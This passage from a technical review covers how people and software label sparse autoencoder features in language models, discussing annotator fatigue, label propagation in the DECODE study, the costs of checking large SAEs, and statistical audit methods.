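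The breaks had no significant effect on accuracy or speed. *TruEyes* (2022) summarizes another experiment, by Dai and colleagues, in which workers given games and comics stayed longer and worked faster, but the quality of their work did not change. Checking features involves a lot of reading, so it is probably closer to rating Wikipedia articles than to judging images. Breaks may help people finish a session, but these experiments give no reason to expect better answers.

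### Effects of the previous items

An annotator who knows a category well can still overlook it after a long time without seeing an example. *Modeling and mitigating human annotation errors to design efficient stream processing systems* (Pandey, Purohit and colleagues, 2020) calls this a slip, and reserves "mistake" for errors by someone who hasn't learned the category.

In one study, crowdworkers sorted about 20 tweets about hurricanes into categories. One category, people affected by the disaster, appeared twice near the beginning and once more after roughly 15 other tweets. Workers misclassified these tweets 32% of the time at the first position, 18% at the second, and 48% at the third. The researchers rotated the three tweets among the positions, so the higher error rate at the third wasn't due to a harder tweet.

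The gap seems to have mattered more than any boredom near the end. In a second sequence, where the same category appeared at regular intervals, workers got its last appearance wrong only 18% of the time. However, the two sequences had only 44 and 38 usable responses.

Pandey and colleagues then simulated an active learning system that skips items whose category has come up too often. It trained better classifiers than an ordinary uncertainty rule when the simulated annotators forgot categories, and similar ones when they didn't. This shows that the remedy works if people forget the way the simulated annotators did.

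Neighboring items can also shift an annotator's standards. *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) reports that one annotator noticed that after several highly subjective texts in a row, the next ones seemed more objective. Similarly, a label that is slightly too broad may look fine after three absurd ones. Giving each annotator a different random order prevents this from affecting the same features every time.

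The order of questions about a single item matters too. In *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023), annotators marked 40.0% of tweets as offensive when they judged hate speech and offensive language on one screen, but 33.8% in one version that asked about them in sequence. A team comparing results across sessions should keep the questions in the same order.

### When wrong labels are rare

People often miss things that seldom appear, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) cites visual search experiments in which miss rates rose from 10% to 30–40% just because targets became rarer. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites a simulated baggage-screening task in which reducing the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the miss rate. Trained radiologists and airport security officers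 show the effect too.

The main cause is usually that people demand more evidence before they report a target, and not that they become worse at recognizing one. Suppose an annotator's impression of how badly a label fits is a number that averages 0 for right labels and 2 for wrong ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. The annotator rejects every label above a threshold $t$. If a share $p$ of the labels is wrong, the threshold that produces the fewest errors is

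$$t = 1 + \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1-p}{p}$$

The annotator in the table always uses this threshold.

| Share of labels that are wrong | Wrong labels missed | Right labels rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16% | 16% |
| 20% | 38% | 5% |
| 10% | 54% | 2% |

When only 10% of labels are wrong, the threshold that produces the fewest total errors misses more than half of the wrong labels. That threshold makes sense if missing a wrong label is as bad as flagging a correct one, but not if the annotator's job is to find wrong labels.

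Mind wandering may also make people miss rare cases. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) recorded how often 60 people's minds wandered while they searched for rare or common targets, and concluded that mind wandering was the main reason they missed the rare ones.

The effect is less clear when people get no feedback, as is normal in feature labeling. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, experts and novices adjusted their thresholds to how common blast cells were only when they received feedback. *How one block of trials influences the next* tested this on an image-labeling app, where 803 people made more than 300,000 judgments about whether skin lesions were melanomas. According to Caruso and colleagues' summary, feedback determined which way people's thresholds moved when melanomas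 were rare. Without feedback, people were somewhat more willing to answer "melanoma".

In other sorting experiments without feedback, people broadened a category as examples of it became rarer. An annotator who hasn't seen a bad label for half an hour might approve the next bad one too easily, or start rejecting labels that are only clumsy.

*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes several attempts to reduce misses, including slowing people down and having them search in pairs. The only one that worked was inserting short bursts with many targets and feedback between longer stretches with few targets and no feedback, but it also produced more false alarms.

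That could still be worthwhile. Suppose 10 of 100 labels are wrong, and a five-minute burst raises the share the annotator catches from 60% to 80%, while false rejections rise from 5% to 10%. The annotator then finds two more wrong labels and rejects 4.5 more right ones. If a second person checks each rejection in a minute, the two extra finds take about 12 minutes including the burst, or 6 minutes each, compared with about 18 minutes each for the first six.

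### Balancing difficulty and monotony

A rule that always picks the most uncertain features keeps wrong labels common in the queue, but it also makes every query hard. Pandey and colleagues cite evidence that a high mental workload increases fatigue and reduces motivation. A queue of mostly correct labels is easier to review, but the annotator gets used to approving them.

A pipeline can adjust how hard labels are to judge separately from how many are wrong. For example, the label "types of cheese" on a feature for errors in code is wrong but takes only seconds to reject. A queue can therefore mix uncertain features with features whose labels are obviously good or obviously bad. Nobody seems to have tested which mixture works best.

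### A two-hour session

The following schedule assumes about a minute per feature.

| Minutes | Activity |
|---|---|
| 0–20 | 20 practice features with known answers, half with wrong labels, and feedback after each |
| 20–45 | 25 queries without feedback |
| 45–55 | Five-minute break, then five practice features with feedback |
| 55–80 | 25 queries without feedback |
| 80–90 | Five-minute break, then five practice features with feedback |
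| 90–115 | 25 queries without feedback |
| 115–120 | Comments on features that seemed ambiguous |

Practice features could come from features that experts have already studied closely, with some labels deliberately altered. Each block of 25 queries includes two planted wrong labels, which also help to measure anchoring. The second and third blocks each repeat three features from the first. That leaves 63 new features in two hours. About a third of them should be random picks from the whole pool and the rest should come from the selection rule, all in random order.

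No one has tested this schedule on features, and the evidence for its parts varies.

| Element | Evidence from other tasks |
|---|---|
| Practice at the start | One small study found an early learning phase on tweets; 20 features is a guess |
| Bursts of wrong labels with feedback | In visual search, bursts increased both detections and false alarms |
| Mixed difficulty | Inferred; one small experiment supports avoiding long gaps between items of a rare category |
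| Repeated items | Researchers have used them to measure consistency, not to improve it |
| Planted errors | Useful for measurement; no clear benefit for accuracy |
| Breaks | People did more work on some tasks, with no clear gain in accuracy |
| Stopping signal | Inferred |

*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting cases with known answers did not improve cancer detection over having two people read each image. So for important features, a second annotator may be a better use of time than more planted errors.

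Giving annotators some items twice shows how stable their judgments are. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a turn of phrase that some readers find annoying, one annotator kept the original label on 61 of 80 hidden repeats and the other on 67. For one annotator, the share marked "annoying" jumped between batches labeled on different days but was steady within each batch. Including the same few features in every session would help a team notice such shifts.

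For yes/no questions, an annotator who makes random errors with probability $e$ gives the same answer twice with probability $(1-e)^2 + e^2$. Someone who repeats 80% of their answers therefore has a random error rate of about 11%. The true rate may be higher, because people can remember their first answer or make the same mistake twice. Six repeats are too few to judge one session, but ten sessions with the same annotator would give 60, enough to estimate the share of matching answers to within about 10 points.

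The system could pause if the annotator approves both planted errors in a block or contradicts at least two of the three repeats. The stopping signal should not depend on speed, since both the Setswana students and Hata and colleagues' crowdworkers sped up without an immediate loss of quality. An alert annotator who normally misses 30% of planted errors will still approve both in 9% of blocks, and one who answers 80% of repeats consistently will contradict at least two in about 10% of blocks. A first failure should therefore lead to a longer break, and only a second should end the session. Annotators should also be free to stop early without losing pay, because that freedom may be one reason long-term crowdworkers stay accurate.

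If the system assigns planted errors to blocks at random, a team can also use them to measure fatigue by comparing the share that annotators miss in the first and third blocks. Twenty sessions would provide 40 planted errors in each of these blocks. The team would then detect a rise in misses from 30% to 60% about four times in five, but would fail to detect a rise from 30% to 50% about half the time.

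## Extending a few human labels to thousands of features

An annotator who reviews 63 new features per two-hour session would need about 260 sessions to get through all 16,384 features of an SAE that is small by current standards. With propagation, the annotator inspects and labels only a few features (manual labels), a classifier learns from those labels, and the classifier then labels the rest (propagated labels).

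### Similar items, same label

An early form of propagation links similar items in a network. Labeled items keep their labels, and each unlabeled item repeatedly takes a weighted average of its neighbors' values until the values settle:

$$y_i \leftarrow \frac{\sum_j w_{ij}\, y_j}{\sum_j w_{ij}}$$

Here $w_{ij}$ is the similarity between items $i$ and $j$, and $y$ runs from 0 ("wrong") to 1 ("right"). A feature with three equally similar neighbors, two labeled right and one labeled wrong, gets a score of 0.67 and counts as right. Other methods describe each item with a list of numbers and train an ordinary classifier on those lists.

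Both approaches assume that similar items have the same label. *Improvability Through Semi-Supervised Learning* (2019), a survey of the theory, describes a formal version in which items fall into clusters and each cluster has one label that is the best guess for all its items. *Graph-based Semi-Supervised Learning via Maximum Discrimination* (2026) gives a simple case where the assumption fails because neighboring clusters have alternating labels, so some items that are close together have different labels.

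Mixed clusters limit how accurate label propagation can be. Suppose a share $p$ of the features in a cluster have the majority label. An annotator labels one feature at random, and the software copies that label to the whole cluster. The expected share of wrong labels is $2p(1-p)$, which is 18% if $p$ is 0.9 and 48% if $p$ is 0.6. Labeling more features by hand would reveal the majority label, but copying it to the whole cluster would still mislabel a share $1-p$ of the features, or 40% when $p$ is 0.6.

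Propagation also copies the annotator's mistakes. With $p$ at 0.9 and an annotator who is wrong 20% of the time, the error after one label rises from 18% to 31%. De Aquino Afonso (2020) notes in *Analysis of label noise in graph-based semi-supervised learning* that most of these methods treat their few labels as correct. Software could detect the least reliable labels when the data fitted the assumption, but this became harder with fewer labels. In *Label Propagation with Weak Supervision*, Pukdee, Sam and colleagues (2022) start from rough guesses about the unlabeled items, and their bound on the error depends on the network's geometry and the quality of the guesses.

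Propagation can work very well on suitable data. Legg, Smith and Downing (2019), in *Visual analytics for collaborative human-machine confidence in human-centric active learning tasks*, tested it on images of handwritten digits. With 100 labeled samples chosen by people, adding inferred labels raised the best accuracy from 80% to 96%. They also tried eight ways for software to choose the samples, and inferred labels raised accuracy by 11 to 26 points with each one. Images of the same digit usually look alike, which propagation needs. But Legg and colleagues also show a 3 in a cluster of 8s, right beside a sample that the software had already selected. A rule that picks samples far apart would not have selected that 3 until much later.

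### Three stages and five categories

Kim and colleagues built DECODE to find faulty automatic labels by combining selection, human review and propagation. They tested it on all 16,384 features of an SAE for one layer of Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight Google model. Each feature has 20 activating passages, five from each of four bands of activation strength. Three language models (Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite) each label every feature. Llama then scores every label by fuzzing and detection, and a third score is based on the similarity between the label's embedding and those of the passages.

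The system also measures how far the three explainers agree. It splits their labels into phrases and groups the phrases with similar meanings. Each explainer's phrases share a total weight of 1. If $n_k$ explainers have a phrase in group $k$, and the phrases in that group have a total weight of $W_k$, the consensus score is

$$S = \frac{1}{3}\sum_k \frac{n_k - 1}{2}\, W_k$$

Suppose three explainers each write two phrases. If all three mention typos and their other phrases are unrelated, the score is 0.5. If only two mention typos, it drops to 0.17.

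Experts using DECODE don't write descriptions. They put each feature into one of five categories, so a manual label here means a category.

| Category | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Incoherent splitting | Two features divide one concept without a clear boundary |
| Well-explained | The automatic labels fit the activating examples |
| Missed syntax | The automatic labels omit a surface pattern, such as a shared part of a word |
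| Missed context | The automatic labels omit a shared topic, domain or tone |
| Noisy activation | The examples have no coherent pattern |

Splitting and noise are faults in the SAE, so a team might need to retrain it. The two "missed" categories are faults of the explainers, which a better prompt might fix. DECODE separates these cases in three stages:

1. Structural soundness looks for incoherent splitting. The expert compares pairs of features whose directions have a cosine similarity of at least 0.40, a default the expert can change. In one pair, feature 13143 fired on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which had its own feature. Each feature looked fine alone, and only the comparison revealed the arbitrary boundary.
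2. Explanation adequacy asks whether the automatic labels fit the examples. By default, features with an average score below 0.35 skip inspection and go straight to the next stage.
3. Failure attribution asks what went wrong with the features that failed the second stage. The expert chooses among missed syntax, missed context and noisy activation, or overrides the earlier decision and marks the feature as well-explained.

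The classifier is a support vector machine, which separates categories with the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. Its inputs are numbers rather than the examples themselves. In the first stage, it receives eight numbers for each pair of features, describing their activity and the similarity of their directions. In the other two stages, it receives 11 numbers for each feature, summarizing the scores, the agreement among explainers and the feature's activity.

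The list of items to inspect changes as labels accumulate. It begins with typical items, 20 in each of the first two stages and 30 in the last. The expert can then switch to the items closest to the classifier's boundary. To find the classifier's confident mistakes, the last phase adds two classifiers of other types and lists items where the main classifier is confident but the majority vote of the three differs from its prediction.

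A chart shows how many predictions change after each new label. Once few predictions change, the expert sets a confidence threshold, and the software labels everything beyond it. These propagated labels count a fifth as much as manual ones when the classifier retrains.

### From about 100 features to 16,384

After a 30-minute tutorial, three researchers with one to three years of experience in interpretability each used DECODE for about two hours. They gave 138, 167 and 168 manual labels in 127, 112 and 132 minutes, respectively. The average time per judgment ranged from 0.47 to 1.08 minutes, depending on the researcher and the stage.

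Many of these judgments only passed a feature on to the next stage. The table shows how many features each expert personally placed in a final category, followed by the total after propagation.

| Category | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incoherent splitting | 26 → 57 | 16 → 18 | 14 → 42 |
| Well-explained | 41 → 8,403 | 40 → 7,567 | 61 → 7,319 |
| Missed syntax | 3 → 70 | 6 → 1,187 | 4 → 820 |
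| Missed context | 2 → 731 | 3 → 243 | 2 → 590 |
| Noisy activation | 16 → 7,123 | 20 → 7,369 | 25 → 7,613 |
| Total | 88 → 16,384 | 85 → 16,384 | 106 → 16,384 |

In all three sessions, 45–51% of features fell in the well-explained category and 43–46% in noisy activation. Kim and colleagues conclude that most failures come from the SAE rather than the explainers. That may be right, but the sessions used the same scores, the same kind of classifier and the same default settings, so they are not independent measurements. The researchers also chose the 0.35 cutoff partly to balance features that pass the second stage against those that fail it, which could partly explain the nearly even split.

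Expert 1's session produced 70 cases of missed syntax, while Expert 2's produced 1,187. Based on their category totals, the two sessions must have put at least 1,363 features in different categories. The real number could be much higher, because two sessions can have similar totals for a category and still disagree about which features belong in it.

The rare categories are based on very few human labels. Experts 1 and 3 each labeled two features as "missed context", and their classifiers extended those labels to 731 and 590 features, respectively. If an expert mislabeled one of the two features, half of that classifier's examples for the category were wrong.

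The experts also spent 119 of their 371 minutes on the first stage, although splitting affected at most 57 features per session. A team mainly interested in faulty automatic labels could shorten that stage and use the time to find more examples of the two "missed" categories.

### What the accuracy scores cover

To measure quality, Kim and colleagues built a reference set from the 233 features that at least one expert had manually placed in a final category. One author and a language model, Claude Opus 4.8, labeled these features independently. The author then read the model's reasons and decided each final label without seeing the experts' labels. This took about eight hours, or two minutes per feature.

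They compared the results using macro-F1. For each category, F1 is

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

where $TP$ is the number of features correctly placed in the category, $FP$ the number wrongly placed there, and $FN$ the number wrongly left out. Macro-F1 is the average over the five categories, so rare categories count as much as common ones. Missed syntax and missed context make up only 27 of the 233 features. A method that got those 27 wrong and everything else right would have an accuracy of 88% but a macro-F1 just under 0.60.

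| Labels tested | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Score thresholds, no human judgment | 0.36 |
| One expert, manual and propagated labels | 0.37–0.41 |
| One expert, manual labels only | 0.60–0.65 |
| One expert, propagated labels only | 0.23–0.29 |
| Two experts combined | 0.50–0.54 |
| Three experts combined | 0.62 |

Two hours of expert work barely improved on the thresholds, and the weak point was propagating the labels. Rare categories can't fully explain the low scores, because even if the propagated labels scored zero on both "missed" categories, their average F1 on the other three would be only 0.38 to 0.48, depending on the expert.

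These figures don't estimate how accurate the labels are across all 16,384 features. The reference set contains only features that an expert inspected, and the selection rules chose many of those because they were hard for a classifier to label. Each expert's propagated labels were therefore tested only on features that the other two experts had inspected. Accuracy on ordinary features is probably higher, but the study doesn't measure it. The thresholds' score of 0.36 covers all 233 features, so it isn't directly comparable with the scores for propagated labels.

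The combined score of 0.62 does not measure how well propagation works. Every feature in the reference set has a manual label from at least one expert, and manual labels always override propagated ones when the labels are combined, so the score uses no propagated labels. The other 16,151 features do not affect it. Most of the improvement came from replacing propagated labels with manual ones, which corrected 158 more labels than it made wrong, summed over the three sessions. Majority voting could affect only the 33 features that more than one expert had labeled, and it produced a net gain of nine. The combined score is no better than single experts' scores on the features they inspected themselves.

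The reference labels reflect one author's reading of the categories. The experts showed moderate to substantial agreement with each other (Cohen's kappa of 0.48 to 0.66), differing mainly in how strictly they separated well-explained features from noisy ones. Part of the gap between 0.62 and a perfect score may therefore be disagreement about category boundaries. Having a second person label the same 233 features would show how much of the gap this disagreement explains.

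The experts and the thresholds also made opposite mistakes. The next table shows recall, the share of each category's features that a method found. The expert figures combine manual and propagated labels.

| Category | Thresholds | Individual experts |
|---|---|---|
| Incoherent splitting | 77% | 23–44% |
| Well-explained | 84% | 55–75% |
| Noisy activation | 10% | 67–87% |

The thresholds put 58% of the noisy features in the well-explained category. Suppose a set of 1,000 features contains 500 that are well-explained and 450 that are noisy. At these rates, the thresholds would list 420 of the good features and 261 of the noisy ones as well-explained, so at least 38% of the list would be unreliable. An expert's list would leave out more good features but include far fewer noisy ones, which is better for someone who plans to build on it.

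This advantage may be smaller in the full set. An expert's manual labels covered 36–45% of the reference set but less than 1% of all features, so the full lists depend almost entirely on propagation.

### The expert who read the suggestions first

For each feature in the second stage, the screen shows the activating examples at the top and the explainers' shared phrases below. People can read them in either order. Experts 1 and 3 looked for a pattern in the examples first, while Expert 2 started with the phrases.

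For feature 10361, the shared phrase was "missing". Expert 2 searched the examples for it, found few matches and rejected the automatic labels. In the third stage, Expert 2 looked more closely, found paraphrases such as "citation omitted", and changed the category to well-explained. The same happened with two other features. Kim and colleagues attribute the three reversals to anchoring and report no such effect for the other two experts.

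Three labels from one person are too few to generalize from, and Expert 2's manual labels had the highest macro-F1 of the three. But the design could reveal only one kind of anchoring. Features whose labels Expert 2 wrongly rejected got a second look in the third stage, while any whose labels Expert 2 accepted too quickly would have been classed as well-explained and not checked again.

Suggestions were also useful. Expert 1 couldn't find a pattern in the examples for feature 582, so they took the suggested phrase "careful examination of records" as a hypothesis, checked it against the examples and found several mismatches. Kim and colleagues recommend that systems require reviewers to examine the evidence before seeing a suggested label, but DECODE's own first stage displays an automatic label above each feature's examples.

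### When people choose what to label

DECODE's software recommends features, but the experts decide when to change phase and how much to propagate. This combination comes from research on visual interactive labeling, in which people see all the items, usually on a map that places similar ones close together, and choose which to label.

In *Comparing Visual-Interactive Labeling with Active Learning*, Bernard, Hutter and colleagues compared 16 people with 16 active learning strategies on images of handwritten digits. The participants only chose which images to label, and the software supplied the correct labels. After 20 labels, classifiers trained on people's choices averaged 96% accuracy at telling two digits apart, compared with 85% for active learning. With all ten digits, the figures were 42% and 35%. A simulation that always picked the most useful next image reached 70%, so neither approach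 was close to the best possible.

People did well early on because they could see the clusters and sample each one. They lost this advantage when they had to assign the labels themselves under time pressure. In a five-minute task with all ten digits, people who could select whole groups on the map labeled about 450 images, far more than with active learning, but their classifiers were less accurate. Many spent their time on large groups of the same digit and never reached some of the other digits.

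*Interactive Visual Labelling versus Active Learning* (Chegini, Bernard and colleagues, 2020) found a similar early advantage. Nine people each chose 30 items from a set of digits and 30 from a set of countries grouped by income, using three types of chart in turn, and the software again supplied the correct labels. Their choices beat the average of three active learning rules with every chart, though active learning caught up on the digits. People tended to skip items close to a cluster because they assumed those items belonged to it, so they would probably have skipped the 3 among the 8s.

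Combining the two approaches may work better than either alone. *VILOD* (2025) describes an experiment in which people chose images from a map with visual cues about which would be most informative. More explicit cues made the classifiers more accurate and people more confident.

A different design organizes labeling by category. In *cVIL*, Matt, Zeppelzauer and Waldner (2024) had people pick a category, look at the images the classifier had placed there, and confirm them one at a time or in a batch. Sixteen people labeled 2,000 photographs by hair color or by whether the person wore glasses. Median accuracy was 98.4%, compared with 96.05% when the same people used a map.

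Those figures exclude one participant, who accidentally selected the wrong category for a batch and whose accuracy dropped dramatically as a result. Propagation carries the same risk, since one click can label thousands of features. DECODE saves a checkpoint before each automatic assignment so the expert can undo it, but this helps only if the expert notices the mistake.

Working by category could also help with DECODE's rarest categories. *Scalable Class-Centric Visual Interactive Labeling* (2025) suggests directing people to whichever category has the fewest labels. After seeing a plot of the categories, Expert 2 had the same idea unprompted and thought of looking for more cases of missed context.

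How far these results apply to features depends on the map, because Bernard and colleagues found that people beat active learning only when the map separated the classes well. An annotator can see that two images show the same digit but can't tell from a dot on a map whether a feature's automatic label is faulty.

### Testing propagated labels

Propagation should work when the numbers that describe a feature reflect what the annotator is judging. Noisy activation is a promising case, because explainers should produce different labels for a feature with no coherent pattern, and those labels should score badly. Missed syntax and missed context are harder to tell apart. A label that omits a spelling pattern may score well on detection and badly on fuzzing, which helps the classifier, but the 11 numbers don't include what the passages have in common. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their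 method fails when different faults produce the same numbers.

Before extending manual labels to other features, a team can test the classifier by hiding each label in turn, training on the rest and checking whether the classifier recovers the hidden one. If it rarely does, there is little reason to trust its labels for thousands of other features. The test is somewhat too strict, because the manually labeled features include many difficult ones.

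Comparing different experts' sessions is another check that takes little effort. If two experts' classifiers disagree about a feature that neither expert inspected, at least one classifier is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence that both are right, since they use the same numbers.

Only new manual labels on randomly chosen features can show how accurate the propagated labels are. Expert 1 proposed something close to this, a random sample of the features that the classifier had labeled with high confidence. For a team that wants a list of well-explained features, the test could work as follows:

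1. Draw 100 features at random from those the classifier labeled well-explained, and 100 from those the score thresholds labeled well-explained.
2. Mix the two samples and hide where each feature came from.
3. Have annotators judge the features by evidence-first review.
4. Compare the share of each sample that is really well-explained.

At the experts' second-stage pace, this would take about three hours. If 80 of the classifier's 100 features passed, the true share would probably be between 71% and 87%. If the true shares were 80% for the classifier and 62% for the thresholds, the test would detect the difference about four times in five.

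Rare categories need their own samples, because a random 100 of all 16,384 features would probably include none of the 70 that Expert 1's classifier labeled as missed syntax. If a category fails the test, the classifier can still help people choose which features to inspect next, because a ranking only has to be better than random order to be useful for that.

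## How far the loop extends to large models

The experts who tested DECODE took about 0.8 minutes per judgment. At that pace, one person would need 218 hours to judge all 16,384 features of the SAE in the test. The largest SAE that Anthropic trained on Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024 has 34 million features, which would take about 227 working years of 2,000 hours each.

More recent public SAEs fall between these two. In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) used SAEs from Gemma Scope 2, a collection that Google DeepMind trained on its Gemma 3 models. Each SAE covers a single layer and has about 65,000 or 262,000 features. The four layers they studied in the 27-billion-parameter model together have more than a million features, which would take one person about seven working years to review.

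### The price of checking everything

The table compares this with the cost of paying crowdworkers or running a language model. The crowd column uses $2.16 per label, the figure from the study of image neurons, though labels based on passages of text would probably cost more. The last two columns use estimates by Paulo and colleagues: $200 to label a million features, and $1,264 to score 100,000 features by both fuzzing and detection with Llama 70B.

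| Features | One expert | Crowdworkers | Automatic labels | Automatic scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 218 hours | $35,000 | $3 | $207 |
| 262,144 | 3,495 hours | $566,000 | $52 | $3,300 |
| 34 million | 453,000 hours | $73 million | $6,800 | $430,000 |

Having a language model check a label costs about 63 times as much as having it write one, because the model must read 100 passages for each of the two scores. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the scorer, the bottom right figure would be about $4 million.

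Large SAEs also need more text, because many of their features are rarely active. Paulo and colleagues ran 10 million tokens through Gemma 2 9B. In an SAE with 131,000 features per layer, 30% of the features were active no more than 200 times and 15% were never active. In an SAE with 16,000 features, only about 10% were active fewer than 200 times. Using text closer to the training data reduced the larger SAE's figures to 15% and 1%. A feature that is never active in the sample has no activating examples to judge, so a pipeline has to process more text to find some.

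Nobody will check 34 million features by hand, but some useful questions about a large model don't require it.

### Estimating the share of good labels

Before using Neuronpedia's labels as training data, Meng and colleagues inspected 200 random features from the 262,000-feature SAE for layer 31. For 155 of them, the strongest activating examples had no coherent pattern. Of the other 45, 22 had inaccurate labels, which left only 23 features (11.5% of the sample) with both a coherent pattern and an accurate label.

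The 95% margin of error for a share $p$ in a random sample of $n$ features is roughly

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The total number of features doesn't appear in this formula, and it hardly matters as long as the sample is a small part of the whole. A slightly more exact version gives a range of about 8% to 17% for this SAE, and would give the same range if the SAE had 34 million features.

Correcting all 22 inaccurate labels in the sample would raise the share of features with a coherent pattern and an accurate label to only 22.5%. The remaining features would need a better SAE or a different kind of evidence. Some features with no visible pattern in their activating examples may still have a clear effect on the model's output, but this check didn't test for that. Meng and colleagues don't report how many people judged each feature or how often the judges agreed.

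The rate of faulty labels in one SAE is a poor guide to the rate in another. In the fall 2025 round of the SPAR research program, Parkhamchuk and Payne checked 50 automatic labels for a 16,000-feature SAE on Gemma 2 2B and found fault with 19 of them (38%). Seven didn't match when the feature was active, and seven described the input although the feature was about what the model would output next. Two were factually wrong, and three were unclear or far too long. The two checks used different standards as well as different models.

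Parkhamchuk and Payne also took the first 50 features on the list instead of a random 50. In Gemma Scope 2, that shortcut would make the labels look better than they are. Its training method gives priority to low-numbered features, and Meng and colleagues found that good labels were concentrated among them.

A fixed number of random checks is therefore a better plan than a fixed percentage. Estimating a rate near 11.5% to within two points requires checking about 980 features, or 13 hours of work, whatever the size of the SAE. The 5% sample that Barez and colleagues give as an example would mean checking 1.7 million features for the largest SAE, or 11 working years. They also want the sample to cover different kinds of features and levels of difficulty, which is a good reason to check more than 980. But checking 200 features from each of 50 groups, or 10,000 in total, would still take 133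 hours.

### Adding model labels to a human audit

A language model can make a small audit more precise even if its judgments are biased. Prediction-powered inference applies the model to a large set of features and uses the human answers to measure and remove its average error. Let $z_i$ be 1 if a person judges label $i$ to be right and 0 otherwise, and let $g_i$ be the model's verdict on the same label. With $L$ randomly chosen features that people have checked and $U$ that only the model has checked, the estimated share of right labels is

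$$\hat\theta = \frac{\lambda}{U}\sum_{j=1}^{U} g_j + \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\left(z_i - \lambda g_i\right)$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much weight the model's verdicts get. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that for any fixed $\lambda$, this estimate is unbiased even when the model's verdicts are not. Setting $\lambda$ to zero leaves only the human answers.

Suppose the model approves 28% of 100,000 labels. People check 200 others, chosen at random, and approve 13% of them, while the model approves 31% of the same 200. The model's approval rate on the sample is 18 points too high, so with $\lambda = 1$ the estimate is 28% minus 18 points, or 10%. The human answers alone would give 13%. The estimate is lower because the sample happened to include a larger share of labels the model approves, 31% rather than 28%.

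The gain depends on how closely the model's verdicts follow the human ones. If the correlation between them is $\rho$ and the unchecked set is very large, the best choice of $\lambda$ multiplies the variance of the estimate by $1-\rho^2$. The next table shows how many human checks alone would give the same variance in this case as 200 human checks combined with the model's verdicts.

| Correlation with human verdicts | 200 checks are worth |
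|---|---|
| 0.2 | 208 |
| 0.5 | 267 |
| 0.7 | 392 |
| 0.9 | 1,053 |

Fuzzing scores had a rank correlation of 0.69 with human ratings in the test by Paulo and colleagues. The scores would almost double the value of an audit if their correlation with yes/no verdicts were as high, but would add almost nothing if it were closer to 0.2.

Skipping the correction is risky. In every real application in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), the interval calculated from uncorrected model predictions missed the true value. *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) illustrates the correction with 100 human labels and 5,000 model labels, which is about the scale a team checking features could manage.

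Several refinements save more human time. In *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024) divide the items into groups and correct each group separately, which can narrow the interval considerably. This should help if, for example, the model is accurate on features about code but much less accurate on features about grammar. *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?* (2024) describes a method that asks the model how confident it is and sends people more of the items it is likely to get wrong. Weighting each answer according to its chance of selection keeps the estimate unbiased, even if the stated confidence is misleading.

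*Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Brawand, Peterson and colleagues, 2026) divides one budget among several models and human annotators. The method sends each item to a group of models whose predictions justify their cost, and it sends people more of the items that those models leave uncertain. An interpretability pipeline could use this method to run embedding scores, which need little compute, on every feature and more compute-intensive scorers on some of them.

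A team may also want to stop as soon as the answer looks clear. Ordinary confidence intervals assume a sample size fixed in advance, and they can miss the true value too often if the team stops when the result looks good. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) presents intervals that remain valid whenever the team stops, even as the method chooses which items people audit.

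All these methods treat the human answers as correct. If the annotators saw the automatic labels first and approved too many, the corrected estimate will be too high by the same amount. The methods also estimate an overall rate and don't identify which labels are wrong.

### Finding a rare feature

Random checks are a slow way to find one particular kind of feature. If a share $p$ of features are of that kind, finding the first one takes about $1/p$ checks on average, and a 95% chance of finding one takes about $3/p$. Suppose 100 of the 34 million features concern nerve agents. A person checking at random would need 340,000 checks on average, which would take more than two working years. A 95% chance of finding one would take nearly seven. Even if none of 200 random features concerns nerve agents, up to 1.5% of all features, or about 500,000, still could.

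A search that uses the model's activity is much faster. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) starts from groups of prompts, such as texts in different languages. Software finds features that are more active on one group than on the others and discards those with small differences, then a language model screens the rest. For five language families, the statistical search produced 8,353 candidates and the language model kept 69. A person could review these in under an hour, though nobody checked how many good candidates the language model had discarded.

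A small test shows what such a search can miss. Researchers had spent about a day studying how a small model closes quotation marks in Python code, and had found four important neurons. The software found two of them in less than two minutes. Of the two it missed, one responds to both single and double quotation marks, so it couldn't show up in a search for differences between them, and the other depended on a type of activity the software didn't measure. A search by prompts also depends on someone thinking of the right prompts, so it won't reveal a dangerous concept that nobody has considered.

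### Labels that software tests and revises

For feature 1013764, people ruled out "misspelled words" by inventing new passages. Agents, language models that can run tools over many steps, now run similar tests. In *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025), GPT-5 proposes four explanations for a feature and writes a passage to test each one. It sees how active the feature was, then accepts, rejects or revises each explanation. One Neuronpedia label described a feature as detecting contractions that end in "n't". The agent tried "won't" and "don't", found no activity, and narrowed the label to "can't".

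Han and colleagues compared the agent's labels with Neuronpedia's on 10 features from each of four layers in three models. They measured how often a passage written from the label activated the feature, and how well the label predicted activity on existing passages. Averaged over the 12 layers, the agent's labels scored 0.59 on the first test, compared with 0.30 for Neuronpedia's, and 0.71 on the second, compared with 0.64. The first test closely resembles what the agent practices while it works, so the smaller gain on the second is probably a fairer measure of how much better its labels are.

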